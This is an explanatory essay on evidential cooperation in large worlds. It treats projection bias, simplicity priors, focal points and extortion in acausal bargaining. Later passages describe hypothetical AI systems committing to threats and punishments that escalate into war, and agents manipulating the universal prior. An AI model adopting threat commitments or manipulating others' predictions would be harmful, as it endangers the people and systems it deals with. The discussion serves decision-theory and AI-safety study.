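These figures assume that the agents go ahead. An agent that expects to gain 3% may decide not to bother, particularly if it first has to do extensive research to find out what others value. If the research uses up the equivalent of 5% of what a type could achieve alone, both types in the square-root case will decline to cooperate. They would have come out 16% ahead even with their mistaken beliefs, and 36% ahead with correct ones. Agents that project their own values onto others can therefore miss out on all the gains from trade, because cooperation looks barely worthwhile to them.

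### Reading one's own tastes into others

An agent can also estimate correctly how many others have different values and still misjudge how those values differ from its own. Suppose the suffering reducer imagines what she would want if she had grown up among the art lovers. She assumes that they enjoy their art but would mostly want less suffering, as she does, if they thought clearly. She then counts much of her work against suffering as help for them.

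This kind of projection can distort the compromise in the same way as a wrong estimate of how common each type is. Suppose A and B deserve equal weight and use the same scale of utility, but an agent of type A thinks B's utility function is a mixture of 60% A's own and 40% what B really wants. When the agent adds the two functions with equal weights, A's values count 1.6 times and B's 0.4 times, which is the same 0.8 to 0.2 division as before. If B's agents make the matching mistake about A, each type again gains 21% instead of 41%, even though everyone knows that the types are equally common.

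Imagining oneself in another's place can also produce help that serves neither side. The suffering reducer may accept that the art lovers want art, but make the art she would like best if she cared about art. Her own values gain nothing from this, and the art lovers may find the result worthless if their values are fragile.

In economics, projection can increase trade. Gagnon-Bartsch's *Taste Projection in Bilateral Trade* models a buyer and a seller who each know what an object is worth to themselves but not to the other. Each names a price, and they trade if the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks. Rational traders hold out for a better deal. The seller asks for more than the object is worth to her and the buyer offers less than it is worth to him, so they sometimes fail to trade when both could have gained. Projection weakens this tendency. A seller who doesn't much want the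 object assumes that buyers don't much want it either, so she asks for less. A buyer who badly wants it assumes that the seller does too, so he offers more. They therefore trade more often when trade would benefit both.

Projection helps here only because both sides were already bargaining for too much, and it counteracts that distortion. Agents who maximize a shared compromise utility function don't bargain for better terms, so they have no such distortion for projection to offset.

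In a sale, each party also knows what the object is worth to them and can refuse a bad price, so the buyer isn't left worse off even if the seller completely misunderstands their tastes. Under ECL, by contrast, the giver chooses the form of help, and the recipient cannot refuse it or ask for something else. ECL's gains come from differences in values, so an agent that underestimates these differences sees fewer reasons to help others beyond what it would have done anyway.

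Another version of Gagnon-Bartsch's model is closer to ECL. In this version, part of the object's value is uncertain and the same for both traders, as with a used car that may have a hidden fault. Traders who project exaggerate how much of the value is common to both of them. They therefore take the other side's willingness to trade as a sign that something is wrong with the deal, and they trade less often than they should. Distant cooperators need not worry about hidden faults, but they too see less to gain from an exchange the more alike they believe their values to be.

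Observing what others do may not correct the mistake. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rosato (2024), in *Quality Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, model consumers who judge a product's quality by how many people bought it at a given price. Those who overestimate how much others share their tastes misjudge the quality. For example, an enthusiast who sees modest sales may conclude that the product is poor, when most people are just less keen on that kind of product. A civilization that studied other species or cultures for clues about alien values could make the same error by attributing a difference in values to a difference in circumstances.

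### Taking one's own situation for everyone's

Agents with accurate views about everyone's values may still assume that others' positions are like their own. Lukas Gloor discusses this in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* and lists many ways in which cooperators' positions can differ. Some value systems are easier to benefit than others. Cooperators can also differ in how much they know about other values, how much they have invested in their current projects, and how far their civilizations have developed.

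Gloor argues that such differences don't rule out cooperation, because agents in different positions can follow the same general rule and act differently on it. But the differences make it easy for an agent to be wrong about which rule it is following. He calls this mistake "superrationalizing". The agent thinks it has chosen a rule that would be best if everyone followed it, when some feature of its own position led it to the choice. Agents who think in the same way from another position will choose a different rule, so the agent doesn't get the help it was counting on.

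He illustrates this with two invented value systems. The Straightforwardists want roughly what most other cooperators want. They notice that they would do very well if everyone took the crude approach of backing whatever is good for many value systems at once, so they decide they don't need to think about cooperation in more detail. The Complicatedists have unusual priorities and get little from the popular projects. Because they fear being left out of the compromise, they resolve to take special care that no value system loses out, and they spend much of their effort on an even rarer one, Supercomplicatedism.

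Each group believes that its choice is evidence that others will choose the same way. But the Straightforwardists think crudely because it suits them, a reason the Complicatedists don't share. The Complicatedists are careful because they are at risk, which the Straightforwardists are not. The two groups share a habit of choosing whichever approach favors their own side. Their mistake resembles that of Dennis, who wanted everyone to cooperate except people called Dennis, but it is harder to spot because neither group's rule names the group.

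An agent can also deceive itself while making a sacrifice. In another of Gloor's examples, the Complicatedists support a popular project that does nothing for their own values. They reason that if they are diligent enough to serve the common good, others will be equally diligent, and whoever is best placed to help Complicatedists will do so. But they have picked the most obvious good cause without checking whether they are unusually well placed to help some rare value system. If even they do this, they have little reason to expect agents who benefit from the popular project to look further.

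Gloor sees the same danger in plans that rely on chance. An agent might promise to spend time on an obscure value system if a die lands on six five times in a row, a 1 in 7,776 chance. If it would back out when that happened, its promise is no evidence that others would keep theirs. An earlier draft of *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* warns that an agent who makes too many mistakes may end up worse off than if it had never considered cooperating.

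Vague rules make superrationalizing easier. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports that people overestimate agreement most on questions that leave the most room for interpretation. They fail to notice that others may understand the options differently. For example, a Straightforwardist may take "Help others when it takes few resources" to mean backing popular projects, while a Complicatedist may take it to mean protecting those whom the popular projects neglect. Both could be sure, correctly, that everyone accepts the rule, even if no two groups act on it in the same way.

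In his LessWrong post on being unusual, Armstrong observes that agents trading acausally have only a statistical picture of one another, however carefully they reason. If you are exceptional in some way, no distant agent knows it, and you can't tell them. A civilization with extraordinary resources, for example, can't expect distant agents to send it more help for that reason.

This limits what an agent can do with Dawes's inference, even when the inference is correct. Suppose everyone starts out 99% sure that a certain type makes up one in a million agents, with a 1% chance that it makes up one in a hundred. An agent who then learns she is of that type has strong evidence for the higher figure and should become about 99% sure of it. Agents of other types have learned almost nothing and still think the type is probably very rare. On average, she expects her type to be about a hundred times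 as common as they do. Even if she is right, they will use their own estimate to decide how much to help her type. As Armstrong notes, only agents of her own type can make her inference, so she should expect to trade mostly with them.

Being unusual also weakens the reason to cooperate. Armstrong imagines that all humans have the same utility function, and that one of them, whose way of making decisions happens to have no connection with anyone else's, gains complete control over what humanity does. Distant agents base their treatment of humanity on what humans are normally like, so this ruler can refuse to cooperate without affecting what humanity receives. Humanity can't exploit this by appointing such a ruler on purpose, because distant agents could predict a deliberate appointment. Armstrong adds that there may be no acausal trade at all if every agent is unusual enough and their values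 are different enough. Someone who assumes that she is typical will miss this possibility and overestimate how much her choice reveals about the choices of others.

### Whether the biases favor each value system equally

Gloor accepts that biases will affect any practical attempt at ECL. But he hopes that if people sincerely try to do what is best for the compromise as a whole, their biases will be as likely to give any particular value system too much weight as too little.

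Krueger and Clement's results count against the idea that sincere effort makes errors random. Their students had no obvious reason to distort their estimates, and some were explicitly warned about the bias and asked to be as accurate as possible. They still overestimated how much others agreed with their answers. Gloor himself warns in the same post that people who take shortcuts may predictably favor some value systems over others.

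A weaker version of his hope is that each value system gets too much weight from its own holders and too little from everyone else, so none comes out ahead. This happened with A and B, where both types gained 21%, but it happened because they were equally common. An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) notes that the false consensus effect is much stronger among people in a minority. Some of this difference is arithmetic. If everyone guesses that two thirds of others agree with them, those in an 80% majority guess 13 points too low, while those in the 20% minority guess 47 points too high.

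Suppose that A actually makes up 80% of agents and B 20%, that each deserves weight in the compromise in proportion to its numbers, and that the value produced grows with the square root of the resources spent. If everyone had correct beliefs, all agents would spend about 94% of their resources on A's values and 6% on B's, and both types would gain 21% compared with no cooperation. If instead each type believes that it makes up 80%, A's agents are right and act as before, but B's agents mistakenly spend 94% of their resources on B's values.

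| | Gain for type A (80% of agents) | Gain for type B (20% of agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Both types have correct beliefs | 21% | 21% |
| Each type believes it makes up 80% | 3% | 94% |

Every agent favors its own side in the same way, but nearly all the benefit goes to the minority. A loses most of its gain even though its estimate is exactly right. If B's agents believed they made up 90% of the population, A would do slightly worse than without cooperation.

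Other biases could push in the opposite direction. Gloor suggests that people with minority values may be drawn to projects the wider community admires, and so neglect their own priorities. People whose values appeal to contrarians may instead avoid popular projects, even when these are the best way to help. Nobody has measured how strong these tendencies are among people who take ECL seriously, let alone among other civilizations, so we have no good reason to expect them to offset projection exactly.

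## Giving too much weight to values that are easy to describe

A tendency to overrate simple values would be more one-sided than projection, where each agent favors its own values. If most reasoners find short, elegant descriptions more plausible or easier to remember, the same few value systems will gain everywhere at the expense of those that take pages to describe. This would resemble the earlier case where everyone overrates type A and type B ends up with less than it would have had without cooperation.

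### Penalizing long descriptions

An agent that knows nothing about distant civilizations still needs starting probabilities for what they might want. It can't give every possible value system the same probability, because there are infinitely many. One option is to favor those with short descriptions.

The best-known prior of this kind is the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. It gives a weight to every program that a certain idealized computer could run. A program L bits long has a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. The probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of the programs that produce it. This equals the chance that the computer would produce the sequence if coin tosses determined each bit of its program.

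If an agent applies the same penalty directly to value systems, ten extra bits of description cut a value system's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, however common it really is. Ten bits is little more than a computer normally uses to store one letter of English text. The suffering reducer can do 100 times as much for the art lovers' values as for her own, but seven extra bits would cut their weight by a factor of 128, and she would go back to reducing suffering. If two value systems actually deserve equal weight and returns are logarithmic, a ten-bit penalty on one of them is as bad as losing 94% of the agent's resources.

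The length of a description also depends on the language. Her values have a short description in a language with a basic command for "suffering", as the art lovers' values do in one with a basic command for "art". Switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes a description's length by at most a fixed number of bits, because a program can translate from one to the other. Agents in ECL never observe the civilizations they are guessing about, so they can't rely on the usual defense of the universal prior, which is that the choice of language hardly matters in the long run because enough observations will outweigh any starting difference. Even if a translator were only ten bits long in each direction, switching languages could change the relative weight of two value systems by a factor of about a million.

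The universal prior is better applied to whole universes. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked which programs would dominate this prior, and Mark Xu later restated his argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some short programs simulate entire universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, shows how much complexity can come from very little code. If a simple universe runs long enough, agents with preferences will probably evolve in it. Their values may be as complicated as ours even though their physics is simple.

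After simulating a universe, a program still has to pick out a civilization in it. Suppose it does this with random bits, and every civilization is equally likely to be chosen. The chance of choosing a particular value system is then the share of civilizations that hold it. The penalty on length affects how much each universe counts, but within a universe, value systems are weighted by how common they are. The universal prior doesn't weight civilizations this equally, because it gives extra weight to places that are easy to specify, such as the spot where a universe began.

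Christiano mainly worried that some of these simulated agents would try to exploit the prior. If they realized that someone elsewhere was using it to make important decisions, they could try to influence those decisions by controlling the part of their universe that serves as the program's output. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) questions whether they could do this, since no computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, so agents inside a program couldn't simulate anyone who uses it. If they could exploit the prior, an agent who relied on it to find partners would give extra weight to those who are good at manipulating strangers' predictions, whether or not they cooperate.

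What we know about evolution is also a reason not to penalize values directly for being complicated. Oesterheld argues that the messiness of human moral intuitions makes evolutionary sense, so we should expect it in other civilizations too. A goal can also be very simple and have hardly any followers, like making as many paperclips as possible. An agent who knows nothing else may reasonably start by favoring values with short descriptions, but even weak evidence about how values arise should outweigh that preference.

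### Mistaking fame for frequency

An agent can also favor simple values without using a formal prior, because those values come to mind first. Gloor, writing for CLR, lists this among the differences between cooperators. Elegant views such as utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total well-being, are probably known to many more agents than parochial views are.

Suppose every civilization knows about utilitarianism and its own local tradition, and gives the two equal weight. If only a tenth of each population is utilitarian, every civilization gives utilitarianism five times the weight its share of the population justifies, while each local tradition receives help only from its own civilization.

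Gloor nevertheless sees good reasons to concentrate on the value systems one knows best. An agent can help them more effectively, and studying three value systems takes less time than studying three hundred. If agents elsewhere follow the same rule, they will look after the value systems they know. But this rule for choosing whom to help doesn't justify the belief that well-known values are common, and it works best if agents correct for the fact that some views are known everywhere.

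The people who write about ECL are an unusual sample. To find out what human cooperators value, Oesterheld looks at surveys of philosophers, LessWrong readers, and effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Many in the last two groups are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. Oesterheld warns that this may be an accident of history and compares them to the computer users of 1970, who had unusual skills and were soon outnumbered by ordinary people. If ECL becomes popular, its supporters may come to resemble everyone else.

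But ECL and simple values may be linked for a reason. Oesterheld suggests that people who already think of goals as utility functions find ECL easier to appreciate. If this is true elsewhere too, values that are easy to write as a formula are more common among cooperators than among agents in general, and deserve some extra weight.

### When nobody is sure what a value system requires

Simple values can receive more than their share of resources even if all the weights are correct, because an agent will spend less on a value system it knows it understands poorly.

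Suppose, in an example made up for this reference, that two value systems each have a weight of 0.5. The agent knows exactly what the first one requires. For the second, it considers ten incompatible versions equally likely, only one of which is right, so each version has an effective weight of 0.05. With square-root returns, the agent spends in proportion to the squares of the weights. The known system counts for 0.5² = 0.25 and the ten versions together for 10 × 0.05² = 0.025, so the known system gets 0.25/0.275, or 91%, of the spending.

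| Returns to resources | Known system | All ten versions together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 0% |
| Square-root | 91% | 9% |
| Logarithmic | 50% | 50% |

If the agent can't find out more, this discount is sensible, because nine tenths of the resources it devotes to the uncertain system go to versions that nobody holds. With square-root returns, dividing resources equally between the two systems would reduce the expected weighted sum by 11%.

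A deal that increases the sum can still leave the holders of the uncertain values worse off. Suppose that half of all agents hold each value system, and that the holders of the second know what they want and divide their resources equally. The first group then gains 66% compared with no cooperation, while the second loses 20% and so has no reason to accept these terms. One remedy is to give the second group more weight. Oesterheld suggests that when agents get a chance to help values they can rarely help, they should perhaps make a special effort, because the holders of those values would otherwise have little incentive to take part.

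The discount also shouldn't be permanent if research could reduce the uncertainty. In the square-root case, learning which version is right would raise the weighted sum by 35%. The agent could spend up to 45% of its resources on finding out and still do at least as well as it would without the research.

In other cases the discount is a mistake from the start. The agent may have divided one value system into versions but not the other, only because the other has a short name. Oesterheld, for example, describes himself as primarily a utilitarian but is unsure what should count as suffering in small minds such as those of insects, and how ethics should deal with infinities. If the "known" system in the example really has three equally likely and incompatible versions, its share falls from 91% to 77%, and if it has ten, its advantage disappears.

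The versions may also have more in common than the agent assumes. Suppose one project would serve all ten half as well as a project designed for the right one. The agent should then spend 20% of its resources on this project instead of spreading 9% across ten separate ones.

An agent can also count the same uncertainty twice. It might halve the weight of the second system because it understands that system poorly, and then divide what is left among the ten versions. This cuts the system's share from 9% to about 2%.

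### Simple values as a meeting place

The simplicity that causes these errors can also help agents who cannot communicate with each other. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people in this position can often coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, which is now called a focal point or Schelling point.

Oesterheld shows how much this can help with a game adapted from Hofstadter. A trillionaire writes to twenty people and promises a billion dollars to each person who replies, but only if exactly five do. If nothing distinguishes the players, their best strategy is for each to reply with probability one quarter, which gives about a 20% chance that anyone wins. Now suppose each letter has a different number from 1 to 20 on the back. If all the players decide, before they look, that only numbers 1 to 5 will reply, they are certain to succeed. The numbers 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12 would work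 just as well, but nobody would expect the others to think of them.

Many focal points on Earth are conventions, such as driving on the right, which distant civilizations don't share, but simple ideas might be available to everyone. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that a civilization should ask what civilizations in general would value, so that many of them reward it at once, rather than look for individual trading partners. In his view, whatever is common becomes a focal point for what agents agree to treat as desirable, which makes it more common.

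Critch's leading candidate for a widespread value is respect for boundaries, which include cell membranes, skin, garden fences and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He thinks a rule against entering someone's home uninvited is much more likely to be widespread than a rule about following each season's fashions. But simplicity isn't enough to make a value widespread, since he also thinks civilizations pay far more attention to some concepts than to paperclips, even though paperclips are about as simple.

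A reviewer of the post found the role of boundaries plausible but far from clear, and noted that Critch had offered little math to support it. The reviewer also doubted that human moral philosophy is a good guide to norms across the multiverse. For all we know, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we haven't discovered. That norm would be simple and very common, yet we would have missed it.

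The 2026 essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* looks more closely at when such coordination succeeds. Suppose you have agreed to meet a friend in Paris tomorrow but haven't settled on a time or place. If the whole city's phone network has failed and you both know it, you can go to the Eiffel Tower at noon with some confidence, because you know your friend is guessing too. If you have only lost your own phone, your friend may have sent you directions and be waiting somewhere else.

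*Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* imagines a vast population of civilizations that all try to give the same answer to a moral question. They share so little background that they are likely to agree only on very simple, general ideas, such as that lying is bad. The essay distinguishes the answer they would converge on from what is actually good. A commenter adds that the answer depends on how one divides up the question. A civilization that steals only from outsiders might agree that "stealing is bad" is the obvious answer, but find it more natural to ask separately about stealing from insiders and from outsiders.

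ECL also differs from this game in that a compromise utility function is supposed to give each partner's values their share, including values that nobody would name first. In the game, players try to name the most popular answer, and less popular answers get nothing.

### Concerns that many agents share

Another argument for favoring some values over others is that more agents share them. Oesterheld imagines people who all care about justice, welfare and freedom, but also have separate concerns, such as personal interests and loyalty to a group. They can gain by moving resources from their separate concerns to the shared ones.

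For example, suppose ten civilizations have one unit of resources each. A unit spent on a civilization's private concern is worth 1 to that civilization and nothing to the rest. A unit spent on the shared concern is worth 0.2 to each of the ten. Acting alone, each civilization spends its unit on its private concern and gets 1. If they all switch to the shared concern, each gets 10 × 0.2 = 2.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) similarly argues that people in the future might all benefit from jointly funding things that many of them want for moral reasons. The gains depend on people having both private and shared goals. Forethought notes that values might instead converge completely, making trade unnecessary, or diverge completely, leaving nothing to fund together.

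The argument fails if the concern isn't shared. If only three of the ten civilizations care about it, those three still get 2 each when everyone switches, but the other seven get nothing, and total value falls from 10 to 6. An agent that mistakes a familiar concern for a universal one can do a lot of harm while believing it is helping everyone.

Oesterheld himself considers the case for shared concerns persuasive but weaker than it first appears. The argument treats each agent's values as a simple sum of shared and private concerns, and real preferences may not fit this model. Most people, for instance, probably care almost exclusively about their own well-being until it reaches a certain level. Agents who have only private concerns lose from the shift toward shared ones. Apparent agreement can also hide conflict, as when a progressive and a libertarian both value fairness, but one considers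 inequality of wealth unfair and the other considers redistribution unfair.

On the other hand, Oesterheld points out that private concerns often cancel out. Many people like Marxism or the United States, but many others dislike them, so it isn't clear that the compromise should promote either. Some evidence also suggests that people's wishes for distant societies are simpler than their wishes for their own lives. He cites Bain and colleagues (2013), who asked people how changes such as legalizing marijuana would affect society by 2050. Only the expectation that a change would make others more caring and moral consistently predicted whether people supported it. Oesterheld regards this evidence as preliminary, since the participants may have valued kindness for its effects on welfare, and the researchers didn't ask about alien societies.

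Even if nearly everyone shares a concern, a value system that contains nothing else may be rare. Most cooperators probably care about welfare, but Oesterheld considers utilitarians extreme because they care about welfare alone. The popularity of a simple concern is a reason to promote that concern, but not to give utilitarianism as a whole more weight than the number of utilitarians justifies.

### When simplicity is a good reason

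A focal point is useful when agents gain by making the same choice, as they do in some ECL decisions. Cooperators waste resources if they use different weights, as Alice and Bob did, so if several methods of setting the weights are equally fair, it makes sense to choose the most obvious one. But the number of art lovers and what they want don't depend on what anyone guesses. If every cooperator concludes that art lovers are rare because their values are hard to describe, the cooperators will agree with each other but will all be wrong.

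It also matters whether the agents who would lose from a choice have reason to make it. The players with numbered letters can all settle on 1 to 5 before turning them over, because each player is equally likely to win. Agents choosing among value systems usually already know their own values, so they can easily repeat the Straightforwardists' mistake of picking a rule because it suits them.

The suffering reducer can therefore adopt equal weights on a common scale, partly because other cooperators are likely to think of the same rule. If she instead favors values that can be described in a sentence, as hers can, she shouldn't expect art lovers who need a whole book to explain their values to make the same choice.

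## Giving too much weight to agents who make threats

Simple values can gain extra weight without anyone intending it, but an agent might also try to increase the weight of its values on purpose, by committing to do harm unless others promote them. Suppose the suffering reducer suspects that some distant civilization would fill its region with suffering unless agents like her worked for its goals. She will never receive a demand, but she can guess what it would be and must decide whether that guess should affect what she does.

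### What counts as extortion

In *Extortion and trade negotiations* (2016), Stuart Armstrong describes extortion as a sequence of choices. One agent can make a threat or leave things as they would otherwise be, which he calls the default. If there is a threat, the victim gives in or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter decides whether to carry it out. The extorter does best if the victim gives in, while the victim would rather have the default. Carrying out the threat leaves both worse off than the default. A seller who threatens to walk away from a sale is not an extorter in this sense, because a buyer who refuses the price only returns to the default.

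People often disagree about what the default is. In Armstrong's account of the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles. The Soviets thought the default was that any country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey.

In ECL, an agent has to guess what others would do by default from what they want. Suppose the art lovers stage tragedies in which the performers really suffer. If they would do this even if nobody else cared, helping them in return for gentler tragedies is a trade. If they add suffering only because they expect agents like the suffering reducer to make concessions, they are extorting her. She may mistake extortion for trade if she overestimates how much suffering their art requires, or reject real partners as extorters if she underestimates it.

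### How a threat changes the weights

Threats can affect a compromise through the disagreement point, the outcome that bargaining theory assumes if the parties reach no agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains over this point. A party can therefore improve its share by making the disagreement point worse for the other party.

Treutlein illustrates this with a two-player game. The table adds descriptive labels to the options, and each cell lists Player 1's payoff first.

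| | Player 2 helps | Player 2 is selfish | Player 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Player 1 is selfish | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

If both players are selfish, each gets 3. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, because neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. If this equilibrium is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to help, which gives each 4.

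In 1953, the mathematician John Nash proposed a different disagreement point, called the threat point. It is the outcome that results when each player chooses what to do if talks fail, with the aim of getting a better deal. In this game, Player 2 commits to doing harm, which would lower Player 1's payoff by six units and Player 2's by one, compared with the equilibrium. Player 1's best reply is to be selfish, so the threat point is −3 for Player 1 and 2 for Player 2. With this disagreement point, the bargaining solution is for Player 1 always to help and for Player 2 to help only a quarter of the time. Player 1 then gets 2.5 and Player 2 gets 4.75, so Player 1 would have been better off if nobody had cooperated.

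The threat also changes the weights in the compromise. Under Nash's method, a party's weight is inversely proportional to its gain over the disagreement point. If that point is the equilibrium, both players gain 1 and their weights are equal. If it is the threat point, Player 1 gains 5.5 and Player 2 gains 2.75, so Player 2's utility counts twice as much. In the earlier example of two equally common types with square-root returns, if everyone gave A's values twice the weight of B's, type B would end up about 11% worse off than without cooperation.

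Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much for ECL, because nobody makes any explicit threats. Even in ordinary bargaining, using the threat point means assuming that people can credibly commit to actions that would hurt themselves, which humans often can't do. Treutlein also finds it reasonable that rational agents would refuse to give in to coercion. They would then judge a compromise against what would have happened without the threat, even if the other side really had committed to carrying it out.

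But Treutlein doesn't dismiss the problem, because ECL involves no explicit bargaining either. Agents may still use bargaining theory to work out which compromise the others are likely to choose, so what bargainers would threaten may also be relevant. Treutlein proves that the compromise based on the threat point can be a dependency equilibrium, which means that the players can have coherent beliefs that make each player's choice best, given what it indicates about the other's. For instance, Player 1 might believe that Player 2 will do harm if Player 1 refuses these terms. But the outcome in which both players get 4 is also a dependency equilibrium, so Player 1 can't work out from coherence alone which of the two to expect.

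Using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point causes a different problem. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursues only their own goals. The first two can switch to a goal they share and get 8 each, which reduces the third player's payoff to 5. No compromise can give the third player 15 and the other two 8 each, so the first two have reason to ignore any deal that gives everyone at least their equilibrium payoff. The first two benefit directly from switching, so this isn't extortion, even though the third player loses 10. Treutlein suggests a disagreement point that allows for such coalitions but excludes threats. Each player's payoff at that point is the most they could get if the others responded in the way that is worst for that player but still efficient for some group the others might form.

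### Why the number of extorters isn't fixed

The number of extorters depends partly on how their potential victims behave, whereas the suffering reducer's choices don't change how many art lovers there are.

Suppose a threat earns the extorter G if the victim pays and costs C to carry out if the victim refuses. If *p* is the chance of payment, and the extorter always carries out the threat after a refusal, the threat is worth making only if *p*G is greater than (1 − *p*)C. This means that

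*p* > C / (G + C)

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article about how threats work, Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and $500 of her own, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Her threat is worth making if Bob is more than one third likely to pay. The article then gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, so the threat is worth making only if he is more than about 71% likely to pay.

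Some agents might make threats no matter how unlikely their victims are to give in. They may have committed to doing so before learning how their victims would respond, or they may lose nothing by doing harm. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the agents who could threaten you will do so unconditionally, and another 9% will do so only if you would give in. You lose 10 units of value if you give in to a threat and 50 if it is carried out.

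If your policy is to give in, both groups threaten you, and you lose 10% × 10 = 1.0 on average. If your policy is to refuse, only the first group does, and you lose 1% × 50 = 0.5. But if you mistakenly think that all 10% would threaten you whatever you did, you expect to lose 10% × 50 = 5.0 by refusing, so you give in. You then give the extorters twice what you would have lost by refusing, and most of them threaten you only because you give in.

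You can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how many agents threaten unconditionally. Suppose 4% of agents threaten unconditionally and 6% conditionally, but you believe the figures are 1% and 9%. You refuse and lose 2.0 on average, when you would have lost only 1.0 by giving in.

| Average loss | 1% unconditional, 9% conditional | 4% unconditional, 6% conditional | All 10% unconditional |
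|---|---|---|---|
| You always pay | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| You always refuse | 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

With these costs, refusing is better if fewer than a fifth of those who would threaten a payer are unconditional. Someone who always pays can't learn this share from experience, because all three populations make the same number of threats against payers. Under ECL, an agent doesn't even learn how many threats there are.

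The advantage of refusing also depends on whether conditional extorters can tell who would refuse. If some of them mistakenly think you would give in, they will threaten you and carry out the threat when you refuse. In the first population, refusing stops being the better policy once they make this mistake more than one time in nine.

Underestimating the unconditional group can be especially harmful for agents who care more about preventing bad things than about creating good ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay about bargaining between groups with different values in humanity's future, gives the example of someone who extorts an animal lover by threatening to mistreat animals. It warns that even a small risk of threats being carried out could destroy much of the future's value on views that give more weight to bad outcomes. For example, if a unit of resources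 can do 100 times as much harm as good, using 1% of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel out the good done by the other 99%.

Forethought also worries that people with the right moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought says it has not studied threats closely, and notes that little has been published about them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely. Reliable estimates of how many agents would make threats, even among humans, are therefore unlikely to appear soon.

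### What a refusal can show about distant extorters

Distant extorters know agents like the suffering reducer only statistically, so her refusal is useful mainly as evidence that many similar agents refuse too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that threats are pointless in a population whose members never give in and are quick to punish extorters.

A small drop in the share of agents who pay may not stop the threats. Suppose that extorters can't tell their victims apart and, like Alice, make threats only when the chance of payment is above one third. If the suffering reducer's decision to refuse lowers her estimate of the share of payers from 40% to 30%, she should expect conditional threats to stop. If it lowers the share only from 90% to 80%, the threats will continue, and she will have given up the option of buying the extorters off. To choose well, she needs to know how many others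 pay and how closely their decisions follow hers.

The same kind of evidence gives potential extorters a reason not to extort. An agent who decides to extort others learns that similar reasoners probably do so too, and that it may be one of their victims. This reason is weaker for an agent who is confident that nobody could threaten it. But *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that even such an agent might refrain if it follows the policy it would have chosen before knowing whether it would be an extorter or a victim. Extorters may therefore be rarer among the superrational reasoners whose values an agent should weigh under ECL than among powerful agents in general.

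An extorter's values may also have peaceful supporters. If a few art lovers make threats, the suffering reducer shouldn't give art more weight in response, but it shouldn't reduce that weight to zero either. The art lovers who cooperate are still partners, and they deserve the weight they would have had if the others had made no threats.

### Committing before the other side does

Agents who know that credible threats work have an incentive to commit themselves early. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) discusses agents who choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Kokotajlo calls them both "bullies" and "cowards", because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they usually give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first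 to swerve loses. The first driver to throw away the steering wheel wins, but if both throw it away at the same time, they crash.

When agents predict each other, which one commits first depends little on clock time. Kokotajlo explains that each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and adapts to the commitments it has learned about so far. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has thought much about the others, even though all the agents would benefit if they all thought longer.

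Commitments meant to deter extortion can also cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

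In 2025, the forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that an agent avoid simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment, since a threat it hasn't thought about can't influence it. Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might serve the more modest purpose of keeping a small overlap between the two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

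ECL partly avoids such races because it doesn't require agents to predict one another individually. A distant civilization gains nothing by committing to a threat if nobody predicts it. The suffering reducer becomes vulnerable when she speculates about what particular extorters might demand and adjusts her weights to satisfy them, because an extorter who could foresee this would have a reason to make the threat.

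An agent can still commit to the wrong thing if it decides in ignorance. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource. If there is a delay before either can verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand, even though they can't both receive 60%.

### Bargaining without rewarding threats

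Some researchers are looking for ways to divide gains that give nobody a reason to acquire new means of doing harm. Treutlein suggests that work on ECL should consider one such proposal, the ROSE value, which the forum writer Diffractor published in 2022. In its simplest form, it applies to two players who can pay each other. Each calculates how much they could get by moving first, which means committing to an action and paying the other just enough to choose the response with the largest combined payoff. The players then choose the pair of actions with the largest combined payoff overall, and divide it so that the difference between their shares equals the difference between the two amounts they calculated.

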